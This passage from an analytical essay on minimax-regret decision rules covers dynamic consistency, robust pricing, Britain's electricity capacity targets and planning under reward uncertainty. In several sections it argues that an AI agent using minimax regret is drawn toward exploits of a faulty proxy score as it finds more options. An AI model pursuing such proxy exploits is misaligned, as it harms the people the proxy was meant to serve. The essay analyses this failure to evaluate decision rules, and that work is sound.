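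Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, develops this objection for choices made over time. In one example with two states, option $f$ pays 2 in both, $g$ pays 4 and 1, and $h$ pays −1 and 5. With all three available, their largest regrets are 3, 4 and 5, so the decision-maker chooses $f$. But suppose they must first discard either $h$ or both $f$ and $g$. They discard $h$ because they want $f$. The largest regrets of $f$ and $g$ are then 2 and 1, so they choose $g$ instead.

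In another of Hayashi's examples, an investor must sell a stock within two periods. At the start, the plan with the smallest maximum regret is to hold the stock, then keep it if the price rises and sell it if the price falls. The price then falls by 7. Selling now means a loss of 7, while holding ends in a total gain of 4 or loss of 16. Selling has a regret of 11 if the price recovers, and holding has a regret of 9 if it keeps falling, so the investor holds, contrary to the original plan.

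The decision changed because the investor can no longer sell at the start for no gain or loss. The plan already allowed for the fall in price. If selling at the start still counted as an option, holding on would have a regret of 16 and the investor would sell as planned. So losing a safe option can push a regret-minimizing agent toward risk, much as gaining a risky one can. Hayashi acknowledges that counting past options might remove some inconsistencies of this kind, but assumes that only the options still available matter. Under this assumption, Hayashi proves that full consistency over time rules out any dependence on the option set, however small.

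### The case for letting the options matter

Despite these results, Hayashi also gives the best argument for letting the choice depend on the option set. On this view, a decision is a mistake if a better option was available in the state that turned out to be true. An option that was never available can't make a decision a mistake. What counts as a mistake therefore depends on the option set, and the choices made by a rule meant to limit mistakes have to depend on it too.

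Hayashi's example is a choice of how far to move along a line from a safe point to a risky one, with payoffs in two states of (0, 0) and $(a, -b)$. As in the treatment problem, maximin stays at the safe point and minimax regret moves a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the way to the risky one. With $a = b = 10$, minimax regret picks (5, −5). If the line is extended to (20, −20), it picks (10, −10). Hayashi points out that a moderately cautious rule that chose (5, −5) on the shorter line would still choose it on the longer one, although that point would now fall 15 short of the best payoff in the first state instead of 5.

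Whether that 15 is a reason to go further depends on how seriously one takes the first state. If the state is that a drug works, the missing 15 is a real loss to patients' health, and it would be strange to ignore it because it was out of reach last year. If the state is "the proxy is right" and the line measures how hard the agent optimizes the proxy, then extending the line doubles the agent's loss if the proxy is wrong, all because of a hypothesis that may have little support. Neither Hayashi's argument nor the rule distinguishes these cases.

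There are also axioms behind minimax regret. An axiomatic defence lists simple conditions on choices and proves that only one rule, or one family of rules, meets them all. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) does this for a general model of anticipated regret in which minimax regret is a special case. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, unifies several such results. As Anderson and Zachary describe them, Stoye's axioms include two weaker substitutes for independence of irrelevant alternatives:

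- If all the existing options have the same outcome in every scenario, a new option can't change the choice unless the agent chooses the new option.
- If some existing option is at least as good as the new one in every scenario, possibly a different option in each, the new one can't change the choice unless the agent chooses it.

These axioms offer some protection, because nobody could steer the agent by proposing options that are poor under every hypothesis. They don't protect against an exploit with a record proxy score, because it is better than every existing option under the proxy hypothesis.

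Stoye treats failures of independence as the sign that a decision-maker lacks definite probabilities. By that reasoning, the switch from A to B would be a normal consequence of deep uncertainty. This seems to me the weakest part of the defence as applied to exploits, because maximin doesn't use probabilities either and still selects A.

 

Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that John Milnor's 1954 axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. Minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way. The values of A, B and E overlap between the two hypotheses, but a designer couldn't rely on Milnor's result if the proxy hypothesis put every option far above anything possible under the other one.

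### An agent that keeps finding new options

None of these authors discusses an AI system that optimizes a faulty proxy. What follows is inference from the arithmetic and the two lemmas.

A more capable agent has more options. Suppose it gets better at finding ways to raise the proxy score, and X rises from 9 to 12 to 30. Under minimax regret, the pure choice goes from A to B to E, and the value if the proxy is wrong falls from 9 to 3 to −10, even though the designer's hypotheses and the values of A and B stay the same. Under maximin, a new option changes the choice only if its lowest value is higher than the current choice's, so finding more options never reduces the value the agent can guarantee.

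An agent that averages over the hypotheses is also vulnerable to exploits. With even odds, it takes E once X passes 23, while minimax regret takes E once X passes 27. But it skips B, and the designer can assign the proxy lower odds of being right. At 10 percent, the agent stays with A until X reaches 175.

Minimax regret has no such setting, and this matters most when X is very large. If the call centre's count shows one person finishing 400 calls an hour, the most likely explanation is that the count no longer measures help. A sensible manager would trust the proxy less, but minimax regret gives the proxy hypothesis more influence as the score becomes more absurd.

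Blocking the exploit may not be enough. If a filter stops the agent from carrying out E, but the agent still computes regret against the best option it knows about, the benchmark stays at 20 and the agent still chooses B. One way to get back to A is to remove E from the comparison as well. That requires someone to recognize E as an exploit, and if they could do this reliably for every option, the faulty proxy would be much less of a problem.

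Adding options can shift the minimax-regret choice in either direction, depending on what the agent finds. Option F restored the choice of A because F is extremely good if the proxy is wrong. In practice, I expect searches to find more options like E, because a search needs a score to improve and the proxy is the score the agent has.

 

The agent could also decide which options to keep open. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) models people who expect to feel regret when their choice turns out worse than another they could have made, and who may therefore prefer to have fewer options. In the example, finding E raises the minimax regret from 4 to 12, so an agent of this kind would rather not have E. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) notes that regret in Sarver's model affects only the ranking of sets of options, while expected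 utility ranks the individual options. Minimax regret would be a poor rule for ranking the sets themselves. An agent with a single option never has any regret, so the rule would rank having only E equal to having only A.

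## Setting a price for a buyer of unknown value

In the last example the exploit had one possible score, X. A seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay faces a range of possible upsides, and economists have solved this problem exactly. Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, studied a seller who knows only the range of the buyer's possible values and wants to minimize regret. Hartline (2026) works through the problem for three criteria in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, a review of how to design auctions and prices with little information about buyers.

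A seller has one item and one buyer. The buyer's value $v$, the most the buyer would pay, lies somewhere between 1 and $h$. The seller names a price $p$. If $p$ is at most $v$, the buyer accepts and the seller earns $p$. Otherwise the seller earns nothing. Each $v$ in the range is a hypothesis, and a seller who knew $v$ would charge $v$. The seller's regret is therefore $v-p$ if the buyer accepts and $v$ if the buyer refuses.

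The seller may also face many buyers with different values, and then regret is the shortfall from the revenue that the best single price for that population would earn. This doesn't raise the worst-case regret. The best single price earns at most the average value per buyer, so the regret can't exceed the average regret over individual buyers.

### Three ways to set the price

Under maximin the seller charges 1, because any higher price earns nothing if the buyer's value is 1. The guaranteed revenue is 1, and the largest regret is $h-1$, or 99 if $h = 100$.

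Suppose the seller must name a single price $p$ and wants to minimize the largest regret. If the buyer's value $v$ equals the highest possible value $h$, the regret is $h-p$. If $v$ is just below $p$, the buyer refuses and the regret is almost $p$. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when $p = h/2$, so with $h = 100$ the seller charges 50 and the largest regret is 50.

Drawing the price at random does better. Let $g(p)$ be the probability density of the price, and look for a density that makes the regret the same for every buyer who might accept. If the buyer's value rises slightly from $v$, the best attainable revenue rises by the same amount, and the seller's average revenue rises by $v\,g(v)$ times that amount. The regret stays constant if these are equal, which requires $g(v) = 1/v$. Prices can't go above $h$, since nobody would accept them, so the density runs down from $h$ until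 the total probability reaches 1. That happens at $h/e$, where $e \approx 2.718$, because $\ln h - \ln(h/e) = 1$. (Hartline assumes that $h$ is at least $e$, so that $h/e$ isn't below the bottom of the range.)

From a buyer with $v \geq h/e$, the seller then earns on average

$$\int_{h/e}^{v} p \cdot \frac{1}{p}\,dp = v - \frac{h}{e},$$

so the regret is $h/e$ whatever the buyer's value. A buyer with a lower value never buys, and the regret is that value, which is less than $h/e$. With $h = 100$, the price lies between 36.8 and 100, and the largest regret is 36.8.

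The third criterion is to maximize the lowest ratio, across the hypotheses, of the seller's revenue to the best attainable revenue. The same method works, except that the average revenue must now be a fixed fraction $\rho$ of $v$. The seller charges exactly 1 with probability $\rho$ and otherwise draws a price between 1 and $h$ with density $\rho/p$. The probabilities add up to 1 if $\rho = 1/(1+\ln h)$, which is 0.178 for $h = 100$.

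The table compares the three solutions for $h = 100$. Revenue is an average over the random prices.

| Criterion | Price | Median price | Guaranteed revenue | Lowest ratio to best revenue | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Minimax regret | Random, 36.8 to 100 | 60.7 | 0 | 0 | 36.8 |
| Best worst-case ratio | Random, 1 to 100 | 6.1 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 82.2 |

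### Why no price does better on regret

The pricing rule above keeps the seller's regret at or below 36.8. To prove that no other rule can guarantee a lower limit, Hartline uses a game against nature like the one in the treatment problem.

1. Write $\delta$ for $h/e$. Nature draws $v$ between $\delta$ and $h$ so that the chance of its being at least $p$ is $\delta/p$. This leaves a probability of $\delta/h = 1/e$, about 37 percent, that $v$ is exactly $h$.
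2. A price $p$ in this range sells with probability $\delta/p$, so it earns $\delta$ on average. Lower prices always sell but earn less than $\delta$. The seller therefore can't earn more than $\delta$.
3. The buyer's average value is $\delta + \int_\delta^h (\delta/v)\,dv = 2\delta$.
4. The average regret is thus at least $2\delta - \delta = \delta$, whatever the seller does. Since an average can't exceed the maximum, every pricing rule has a regret of at least $\delta$ for some value of $v$.

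With $h = 100$, nature's distribution, the least favourable prior, has an average value of 73.6, and no buyer has a value below 36.8. The highest value, $h$, has a probability of 37 percent however large $h$ is, because the rest of the distribution scales up with it. In the treatment problem, by contrast, the good case becomes less probable as its value rises.

### How the highest value sets the price range

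Both ends of the price range, $h/e$ and $h$, depend only on the highest possible value, $h$, and not on the lowest, 1. Bergemann and Schlag explain that buyers with low values can't generate much regret, so the seller prices them out of the market.

If $h$ rises from 100 to 1,000, every price rises tenfold. With $h = 100$, a buyer whose true value is 50 accepts with probability $1 + \ln 0.5$, about 0.31, and the seller earns 13.2 on average. Once $h$ passes 136, the lowest price is above 50 and this buyer never buys. The seller loses the sale only because they now allow that a buyer could be worth more than 136, even though they have no new evidence about buyers worth 50. The maximin price stays at 1 for all these values of $h$.

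Hartline interprets maximin as governed by the cases with little to gain, and minimax regret by those with much to lose. The worst case for maximin is $v = 1$, and he names $v = h$ for regret. His proof differs slightly on regret, because the shortfall is equally large for every value from $h/e$ up. But the size of that shortfall still depends only on $h$, the top of the range.

The seller loses by guessing $h$ either too high or too low. If the seller assumes that $h = 100$ but no buyer would pay more than 30, the seller never sells anything. If the buyer would pay 1,000, the seller sells at an average price of 63.2 and has a regret of about 937, far above the guaranteed 36.8. The guarantee, like those in the earlier cases, depends on realizability.

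### When the range has no top

Hartline's main objection to regret concerns problems where nobody can name a highest value. The smallest possible maximum regret is $h/e$, which grows without limit as $h$ does. If values have no upper limit, every pricing rule has infinite maximum regret, so all rules tie and the seller gets no recommendation, not even to charge a very high price. Regan and Boutilier had to bound their reward functions for a similar reason. Maximin fails when values can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the guaranteed revenue can then be arbitrarily close to zero too, and again every rule ties. Of the three criteria, only the ratio still gives a useful guarantee when the scale of values is unknown.

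A seller could choose some large $h$, but that choice would then determine the prices. Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2025), in *Scale-robust Auctions*, call any selling rule with a fixed dollar threshold, entry fee or cap fragile, because a change of units or inflation can move the values to where the rule does worst. They look for rules that use only relative amounts. With two bidders, the lower bid indicates the rough scale of the values. In their solution, the seller charges the higher bidder the lower bid with probability 0.806, and otherwise asks for about 2.45 times the lower bid and keeps the item if the higher bidder refuses. This earns at least 52 percent of what a seller who knew the distribution of values could earn, provided that the distribution meets a standard regularity condition. It is the best such guarantee among rules that never sell to the lower bidder, though rules that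 sometimes do can beat it very slightly. A seller with one buyer has no second bid to indicate scale, and a designer with one proxy score has the same problem.

In defense of minimax regret, many problems do have a bounded scale. Hartline accepts this, and mentions learning in repeated games and combining several people's forecasts, where the best attainable performance can't grow arbitrarily. He cites work by Guo and colleagues that found regret more informative than the other two criteria for combining forecasts. Minimax regret also limits the loss to a fixed amount. If 100 is a firm ceiling, perhaps because any buyer could get the same item elsewhere for 100, the seller never falls more than 36.8 short. The shortfall could be 82.2 with the best worst-case ratio and 99 with maximin. Regret is the right measure of the three for a seller who cares about how many dollars are forgone.

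So the objection is strongest where the ceiling is a guess. A proxy whose score an agent can keep pushing higher looks much more like that case than like an item with a known retail price, although this comparison is an inference and Hartline deals only with markets.

### What an average or a cap changes

The seller's prices are high partly because the seller knows so little. Suppose the seller must set one price for many buyers and knows that their average value is 10. No price can earn more than 10 per buyer, so regret cannot exceed 10, however large $h$ is. A price above 10 risks that full regret, because every buyer might have a value of exactly 10 and refuse. A price of 9 is safer. If the best price was 9 or lower, the seller forgoes at most 9. If the best price was higher, everyone who would have paid it also pays 9, so with $h = 100$ the seller earns at least 9 percent of the best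 revenue and forgoes at most 9.1. The best single price is therefore below 10, whereas a seller who knows only the range charges 50. Knowing the average limits how many buyers can have a value of 100 (here, at most one in eleven), though any particular buyer still might.

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, measured how much such knowledge helps when the seller can randomize prices. They scored the best rule under each criterion on the other two, as a percentage of the best possible result. If the seller knows an upper and a lower bound on values, the regret-minimizing rule can score 0 percent, as it does in the table above, where it guarantees no revenue. If the seller instead knows an upper bound and the average, that rule's lowest score is 44 percent, and the maximin rule's lowest score rises from 33 to 58 percent. They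 also constructed compromise rules that score at least 58 percent on all three criteria with the two bounds, and at least 92 percent with the upper bound and the average. These figures are the worst results over a grid of cases that they solved by computer.

Regret doesn't favor high prices if the seller starts with a fairly good idea of demand. In *Robust monopoly pricing*, Bergemann and Schlag (2011) consider a seller who has a model of demand and allows only for distributions close to it. Maximin and minimax regret then both lead to a lower price than the seller would charge if they were certain of the model. The high prices in the original problem come from combining regret with a very wide set of hypotheses.

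A cap on values can have the opposite effect to the one the regret formula suggests. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden, 2025) studies a seller who names a single price and knows the mean and variance of buyers' values, and possibly their maximum. It uses the ratio criterion rather than regret. The table gives some of its results, rescaled so that the mean and standard deviation are both 50.

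| Highest possible value | Best single price | Guaranteed ratio to best revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 180 | 27.3 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 27.3 | 0.17 |

If no buyer would pay more than 100, only one distribution fits the mean and the variance. Half of the buyers would pay 100 and the other half nothing, so 100 is certainly the best price. A higher cap allows a few buyers to value the item much more while most of the others value it at slightly less than whatever the seller charges. The seller protects against this by charging less. The best price drops suddenly from 50 to 27.3 at a cap somewhere between 160 and 180, and raising the cap further doesn't change it.

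So raising the cap lowers the price here, while doubling the cap in the original regret problem doubles the price. The two sellers differ in both their criterion and their information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either one. It does show that a lower cap doesn't always lead to a more cautious price. A lower cap removes the hypotheses that push the price up for a seller who minimizes regret knowing only the range of possible values, but for the seller who knows the mean and variance, it removes the hypotheses that make a high price dangerous.

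### A refused price and a harmful exploit

Setting a price for a buyer of unknown value is like an agent's problem of deciding how hard to optimize a doubtful proxy. Charging more, like optimizing harder, helps only under the hypotheses with the highest upside. In both problems, the top of the range drives the minimax-regret choice, so a higher top leads to a higher price or harder optimization.

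The resemblance is weaker for harm. A seller whose price is too high loses a sale but is no worse off than before, which is why Hartline treats zero revenue as the status quo. With $h = 100$, maximin guarantees the seller only 1, so giving up that guarantee for a chance at 60 or more seems sensible under most estimates of the odds. An exploit, by contrast, can leave people far worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

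To see what such harm would change, suppose that each refusal costs the seller an amount $C$. The seller then gets $p$ from a sale and $-C$ from a refusal. Adding $C$ to all prices and values turns this back into the original problem, with a range from $1+C$ to $h+C$. The lowest price is therefore

$$\frac{h+C}{e} - C,$$

as long as this is at least 1. With $h = 100$, it falls from 36.8 to 30.5 if a refusal costs 10. Once the cost passes about 57, the seller charges exactly 1 with some probability, and at a cost of 1,000 this probability is 0.91.

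Minimax regret therefore takes harm into account but weighs it against the upside, as the share formula does for patients. Even when a failed sale costs 1,000, a seller with $h = 100$ asks more than 1 about 9 percent of the time. This loses 93 on average if the buyer is worth only 1, and the most the seller could gain from it is 99. If $h$ rises to 100,000 at the same cost, the lowest price is about 36,000, and the seller loses 1,000 for certain whenever the buyer is worth less than that. Maximin keeps the price at 1 and never incurs the cost.

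The seller also learns of a refusal immediately and can charge the next buyer less, whereas a call-centre manager sees only the number of finished calls.

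## Britain's electricity capacity target

British electricity planners who use minimax regret buy extra capacity because the most is at stake in a winter when the power might run out. The seller in the pricing problem charges a high price for a similar reason, since the most revenue is at stake with the highest-value buyers.

Each year, the operator of Britain's electricity system recommends how much generating capacity the government should pay for through auctions, which take place up to four years ahead. If the government buys too little, some homes and firms may lose power, and if it buys too much, consumers pay for power stations nobody needs. In its 2015 Electricity Capacity Report, National Grid, then the operator, used minimax regret, which planners call "least worst regret", to make its recommendation for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios. Five were major scenarios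 with different assumptions about demand and the electricity system, and the other 14 were smaller variations, such as a colder winter or less renewable generation.

### The cost of buying too much or too little

Zachary sets out the calculation. Under scenario $i$, securing $x$ megawatts (MW) of capacity costs

$$C_i(x) = 17{,}000 \times U_i(x) + 49{,}000 \times x.$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is the expected amount of electricity, in megawatt-hours (MWh), that consumers will need but not get over the winter. National Grid valued each missing MWh at £17,000 and priced each MW of new capacity at £49,000 a year.

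An extra MW costs £49,000 and supplies one more MWh in every hour of shortage, which saves £17,000. It is worth buying if the planner expects more than 49,000/17,000, or 2.88, hours of shortage. This is close to the government's reliability standard, which allows an average of 3 hours of shortage a year. If the planner expects 30 hours, an extra MW saves £510,000.

The expected shortage falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises, so each equal addition cuts it by the same proportion. Call the addition that halves it one step. The rate of decline is about the same in all the scenarios, so higher demand moves the regret curve toward more capacity but barely changes its shape. Suppose the planner buys $k$ steps more than the best amount for a scenario, with $k$ negative if the planner buys less. The regret, in units of the yearly cost of one step, is then

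$$R(k) = k - \frac{1-2^{-k}}{\ln 2}.$$

The first term is the cost of the extra capacity and the second is the value of the shortages it prevents.

| Distance from the scenario's best capacity | Regret if the planner bought too much | Regret if the planner bought too little |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 2 steps | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 3 steps | 1.74 | 7.10 |
| 4 steps | 2.65 | 17.64 |

Each extra step of unneeded capacity adds at most 1 to the regret, while each missing step more than doubles it.

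### Two scenarios out of 19

If the planner draws all 19 regret curves on one graph, the largest regret at any capacity is the height of the highest curve there. The planner wants the capacity where this height is lowest. At that capacity, one of the highest curves must be falling and another rising. If they were all falling, buying slightly more would reduce the largest regret, and if they were all rising, buying slightly less would. The best capacity is therefore where a falling curve crosses a rising one, and removing the other 17 curves would not change it.

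In 2015 the curves crossed at 47.8 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of MW). The falling curve was for a scenario called Consumer Power Cold, and the rising one was for Slow Progression Low Demand. Both were among the 14 smaller variations. National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because it chose only among 19 amounts, each just enough to meet the reliability standard in one scenario. It left out the government's scenario to keep the recommendation independent, but this did not change the result. All five major scenarios could have changed without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than the two that set it.

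Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. If a planner chooses $n$ quantities, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the choice, provided that the quantities can vary continuously and the cost or regret functions are suitably convex. With one quantity, two scenarios are enough. The limit doesn't hold when the planner must accept or reject each project on a list. In one of their examples with three projects and five scenarios, the planner accepts no project, but removing any one of the scenarios changes the decision.

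### Guarding against the highest cost instead

A planner could instead apply maximin to costs, choosing the capacity that minimizes the highest cost across the scenarios. Anderson and Zachary report that the cost curves of the two extreme scenarios lie above and below all the others. The highest cost at any capacity is therefore the cost under Consumer Power Cold, so the planner would buy the best amount for that scenario alone. This is more than 47.8 GW, because regret under Consumer Power Cold is still falling at that level.

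Minimax regret also gives weight to the low-demand scenario, where spending too much has a regret of its own. If the best capacities for the two scenarios are $m$ steps apart, Zachary's formula for the exponential case puts the choice

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2^m-1}{m\ln 2}\right)$$

steps above the lower one. The table applies it to invented scenarios, with capacities in steps above the low-demand scenario's best amount in the first row.

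| Best for low demand | Best for high demand | Minimax regret | Lowest maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 |
| −4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

Making the high-demand scenario four steps more extreme raises the minimax-regret purchase by 3.1 steps. Making the low-demand scenario four steps more extreme lowers it by only 0.9 steps, because buying too little is much worse than buying too much. A planner who instead minimizes the highest possible cost matches the full change in the high-demand scenario and ignores the low-demand one.

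Zachary also calculated that 47.8 GW would be the best choice on average if the two extreme scenarios of 2015 had probabilities of 0.68 (low demand) and 0.32 (cold winter). As in the treatment problem, the probability of the high-stakes case falls as that case becomes more extreme. In the invented example, it is 0.29 when the scenarios are four steps apart and 0.18 when they are eight apart, even though the planner buys more in the second case.

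In 2015 the rule happened to give much the same answer as averaging. Equal probabilities on the five major scenarios give 47.7 GW, and equal probabilities on all 19 give 48.0 GW. Zachary explains this by the similar shapes of the regret curves and the fairly even spacing of the scenarios between their extremes. The rule's dependence on two minor scenarios therefore did little harm that year, but a single badly chosen extreme could have changed the target even if the other 18 scenarios had stayed the same.

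### Why the rule buys safety here

Minimax regret leans toward whatever works best in the scenario with the most at stake. For electricity that means more capacity, which shows that the rule has no built-in preference for bold options. Buying one MW less can never save the planner more than £49,000 a year, while the possible loss has no comparable limit over the range that matters to the planner. With an exploit, the possible gain can be larger than the possible loss, since the proxy score may keep rising while the harm in the designer's table stays at −10.

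A large enough harm would also make the rule cautious about an exploit, as a costly refusal did for the seller, but someone would have to put a realistic number on that harm. In Britain that number is the £17,000. In the exponential approximation, doubling it raises both the best capacity in every scenario and the target by one step, and halving it lowers the target by one step.

Even this number is doubtful. The Panel of Technical Experts, which independently reviews the operator's work for the government, notes in its *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) that the £17,000 and £49,000 figures are both more than ten years old. The legal definition of a shortage also includes hours when the operator takes emergency measures without cutting anyone off, while the £17,000 apparently reflects the cost of disconnections. If so, the calculation probably exaggerates the regret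 of buying too little.

Still, the planners have an easier problem than the designer of a reward function. They are unsure how much electricity people will need and how much power stations will supply, but they use the same two prices in every scenario, so they can compare regrets in pounds. A designer who is unsure what people want may have no common unit for the harm and the gain.

### Who chooses the extremes

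The practical difficulty is deciding which scenarios to include. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the National Grid ESO Electricity Capacity Report 2021* (2021) notes that the most pessimistic and most optimistic scenarios essentially determine the outcome. That year, the pessimistic scenario was that many power stations with contracts would fail to provide their capacity, known as non-delivery, and the optimistic one was that more capacity than expected would be provided. The panel worried that both the shortfall and the surplus had become so large that the market might not be working properly, which would undermine the calculation's assumptions.

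The operator recommended 44.1 GW for the auction four years ahead. Its base case, the set of assumptions it considered most suitable as a central forecast, gave 41.3 GW. At £49,000 per MW, the extra 2.8 GW costs about £137 million a year. The operator recommended 4.5 GW for the auction one year ahead, 2.4 GW above the base case, mainly because of a scenario with 5.2 GW of non-delivery. Without that scenario and a similar one with 4.8 GW, the target would have been 4.1 GW.

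Part of the increase came from a change in how the operator combined risks. It had previously taken the square root of the sum of the squares of possible losses from different plants, which is reasonable if the failures are independent. In 2021 it added the losses directly, as if they would all happen together. Possible losses of 3 GW and 4 GW combine to 5 GW under the old method and 7 GW under the new one. Under minimax regret, this change to one scenario raised the national target directly, whereas an averaging rule would have weighted its effect by that scenario's probability. The panel accepted both targets but asked the operator to justify the change, and warned of the cost to society of buying too much capacity.

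The operator has some reason to prefer a pessimistic list of scenarios because, as the panel noted, it would share the reputational damage from a blackout but pays none of the cost of excess capacity. The panel found no evidence that the operator had substantially exploited its position. But whoever writes the list can shift a minimax-regret choice by making one scenario more extreme, just as a firm can by proposing a decoy project, and the change may look like ordinary caution.

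Using more scenarios doesn't remove the problem. Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, criticize earlier energy studies for applying minimax regret to only a few scenarios. They sampled 1,000 scenarios for Switzerland in 2050 and compared ways of using the country's limited supply of wood, manure and other biomass. Making both fuels and chemicals had the lowest maximum regret, 562 million Swiss francs a year, and also the lowest average. Making hydrogen had the second-lowest maximum, 593 million, compared with 677 million for making biomethane, even though hydrogen's average regret of 186 million was more than three times biomethane's. Each maximum still comes from a single scenario. With the strategies held fixed, adding scenarios can raise these maxima but not lower them, so a larger sample gives more chances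 for an unusual case to determine the result.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

The operator, now a public body called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), still uses least worst regret, but the result alone no longer determines the target. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025) describes a departure from earlier practice, in which NESO added a 0.4 GW "risk premium" to the regret result for the auction one year ahead, bringing its recommendation to 5.8 GW. In February 2026 the energy department, DESNZ (2026), raised the target to 6.3 GW to allow for technical considerations and expected non-delivery.

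NESO added another 0.4 GW in 2026. It recommended 5.0 GW for the winter of 2027–28 and 41.4 GW for 2030–31. As energy minister, Shanks (2026) adopted both figures in *Security of Electricity Supply*, a letter to NESO, but held back 0.5 GW of the second for a later auction.

NESO needs the premium because it has moved many uncertainties, such as future demand, out of the scenario list. It now gives them probability distributions and simulates many combinations of them around the base case, which leaves fewer separate scenarios for the regret calculation. According to the Panel of Technical Experts, the premium keeps reliability at the level of earlier recommendations, which the shorter list alone would no longer produce. The earlier recommendations were therefore cautious partly because the list included extreme scenarios, some of which NESO has since removed.

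NESO also treats non-delivery differently for the auction four years ahead. An average of 1.8 GW has dropped out between that auction and the one a year ahead over the last five years, and 2.1 GW over the last three. NESO used these averages to add 2 GW to its 2026 recommendation. Because the 2 GW is an estimate of what usually happens, one exceptional year affects it less than it would affect a worst-case scenario.

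Since 2014, the government and the operator have chosen targets that imply less than the 3 hours of expected shortage in the official standard. The panel has asked the government to review the standard. It also wants NESO to explain how the method will become fully probabilistic and to set formal criteria for any premium. The planners would then have to state how much risk they accept, instead of leaving it to the choice of scenarios as the regret rule allowed.

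## Planning with an uncertain reward function

Regan and Boutilier study a planner that knows exactly how the world responds to each action and is unsure only how much the user values the results. Britain's capacity planners are in the opposite position.

The task is modeled as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to its next state with known probabilities. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. A policy specifies how the agent acts in each state.

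Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency $f(s,a)$ is the total discounted probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, written $r \cdot f$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the frequencies add up to $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so an agent that repeats one action in one state forever collects 20 times the reward for that action. Randomized policies also have frequencies, so the planner can mix actions just as the health agency could split its patients.

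### A game over rewards

The planner has a bounded set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions and looks for the policy that attains

$$\min_f \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_g \; (r \cdot g - r \cdot f).$$

This is a game in which the planner picks $f$, and an adversary replies with a reward function $r$ and the best policy $g$ for it. Regan and Boutilier solve it in rounds:

1. The planner starts with a short list of the adversary's possible replies and finds the policy whose largest regret against that list is smallest.
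2. A second calculation searches the whole set for the reply that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the one from step 1, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the planner adds the new reply to the list and repeats.

The adversary must choose one reward function for the whole run. Regan and Boutilier point out that an adversary who could change the rewards at every step would have too much power, so they can't use the step-by-step methods that solve many maximin problems. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition of regret for sets of decision processes that may differ in both dynamics and rewards.

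Regan and Boutilier (2010) observe in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that the adversary's reply must be optimal for at least one reward function in the set. An exploit therefore affects the planner's regret only if some candidate reward makes it the best policy. The number of policies that meet this condition grows quickly with the number of adjustable parameters in the reward function. In random problems with 64 states, it averaged 2 with two parameters and about 6,100 with eight.

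### How upper limits enter the choice

Suppose the designer gives each reward its own lower and upper limit, as Regan and Boutilier do in their experiments. Frequencies are never negative, so a policy's value is lowest when every reward is at its lower limit. A maximin planner therefore treats the lower limits as the true rewards and ignores the upper ones.

Regret depends on the upper limits of the rewards. Against a rival policy $g$, the worst reward function for $f$ sets a reward to its upper limit wherever $g$ visits more often than $f$, and to its lower limit wherever $f$ visits more often. If $f$ never visits a state with a high upper limit, that limit, multiplied by the time $g$ would spend there, is added to the regret of $f$. A high-upside hypothesis therefore arises whenever nobody has ruled out that the unvisited state is valuable, even if nobody believes that it is.

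A hypothetical agent has a single state and $\gamma = 0.95$. A familiar action has a reward of exactly 1, and an untested one has a reward between −1 and 99. The share formula for patients, applied to time, has the agent spend $98/100$ of its time on the untested action. If that action's reward is really −1, the policy is worth −19.2, whereas always taking the familiar action is worth 20.

Whether a minimax-regret planner tries untested actions depends on how many there are. Suppose there are $n$ of them, each with its own reward between −1 and 99, and the planner must fix its policy in advance, without adjusting it after seeing a reward. Spreading time evenly over the untested actions loses at most 2 per step compared with the familiar action. If the adversary makes one of them valuable, only one $n$th of that time goes to it, which recovers $100/n$ per step. With 2 to 49 untested actions,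 the recovery is larger than the loss, so the planner abandons the familiar action completely. With more than 50, it never tries an untested action.

### The experiments against maximin

In experiments first published in 2009, Regan and Boutilier let the planner ask the user questions. Each question asks whether a particular reward is at least $b$, the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. They tested two ways of choosing the reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other first weights each range by how often the planner's policy or the adversary's policy visits the reward's state and takes its action, so it skips rewards that affect neither policy.

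The experiments used 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards per problem. Each true reward came from a uniform distribution over a fixed interval, with random limits then drawn around it. The simulated user answered every question according to the true reward.

With minimax regret and weighted questions, the planner found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. When the planner asked about the widest range first, it cut this to 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly, because many of the answers did not affect the decision.

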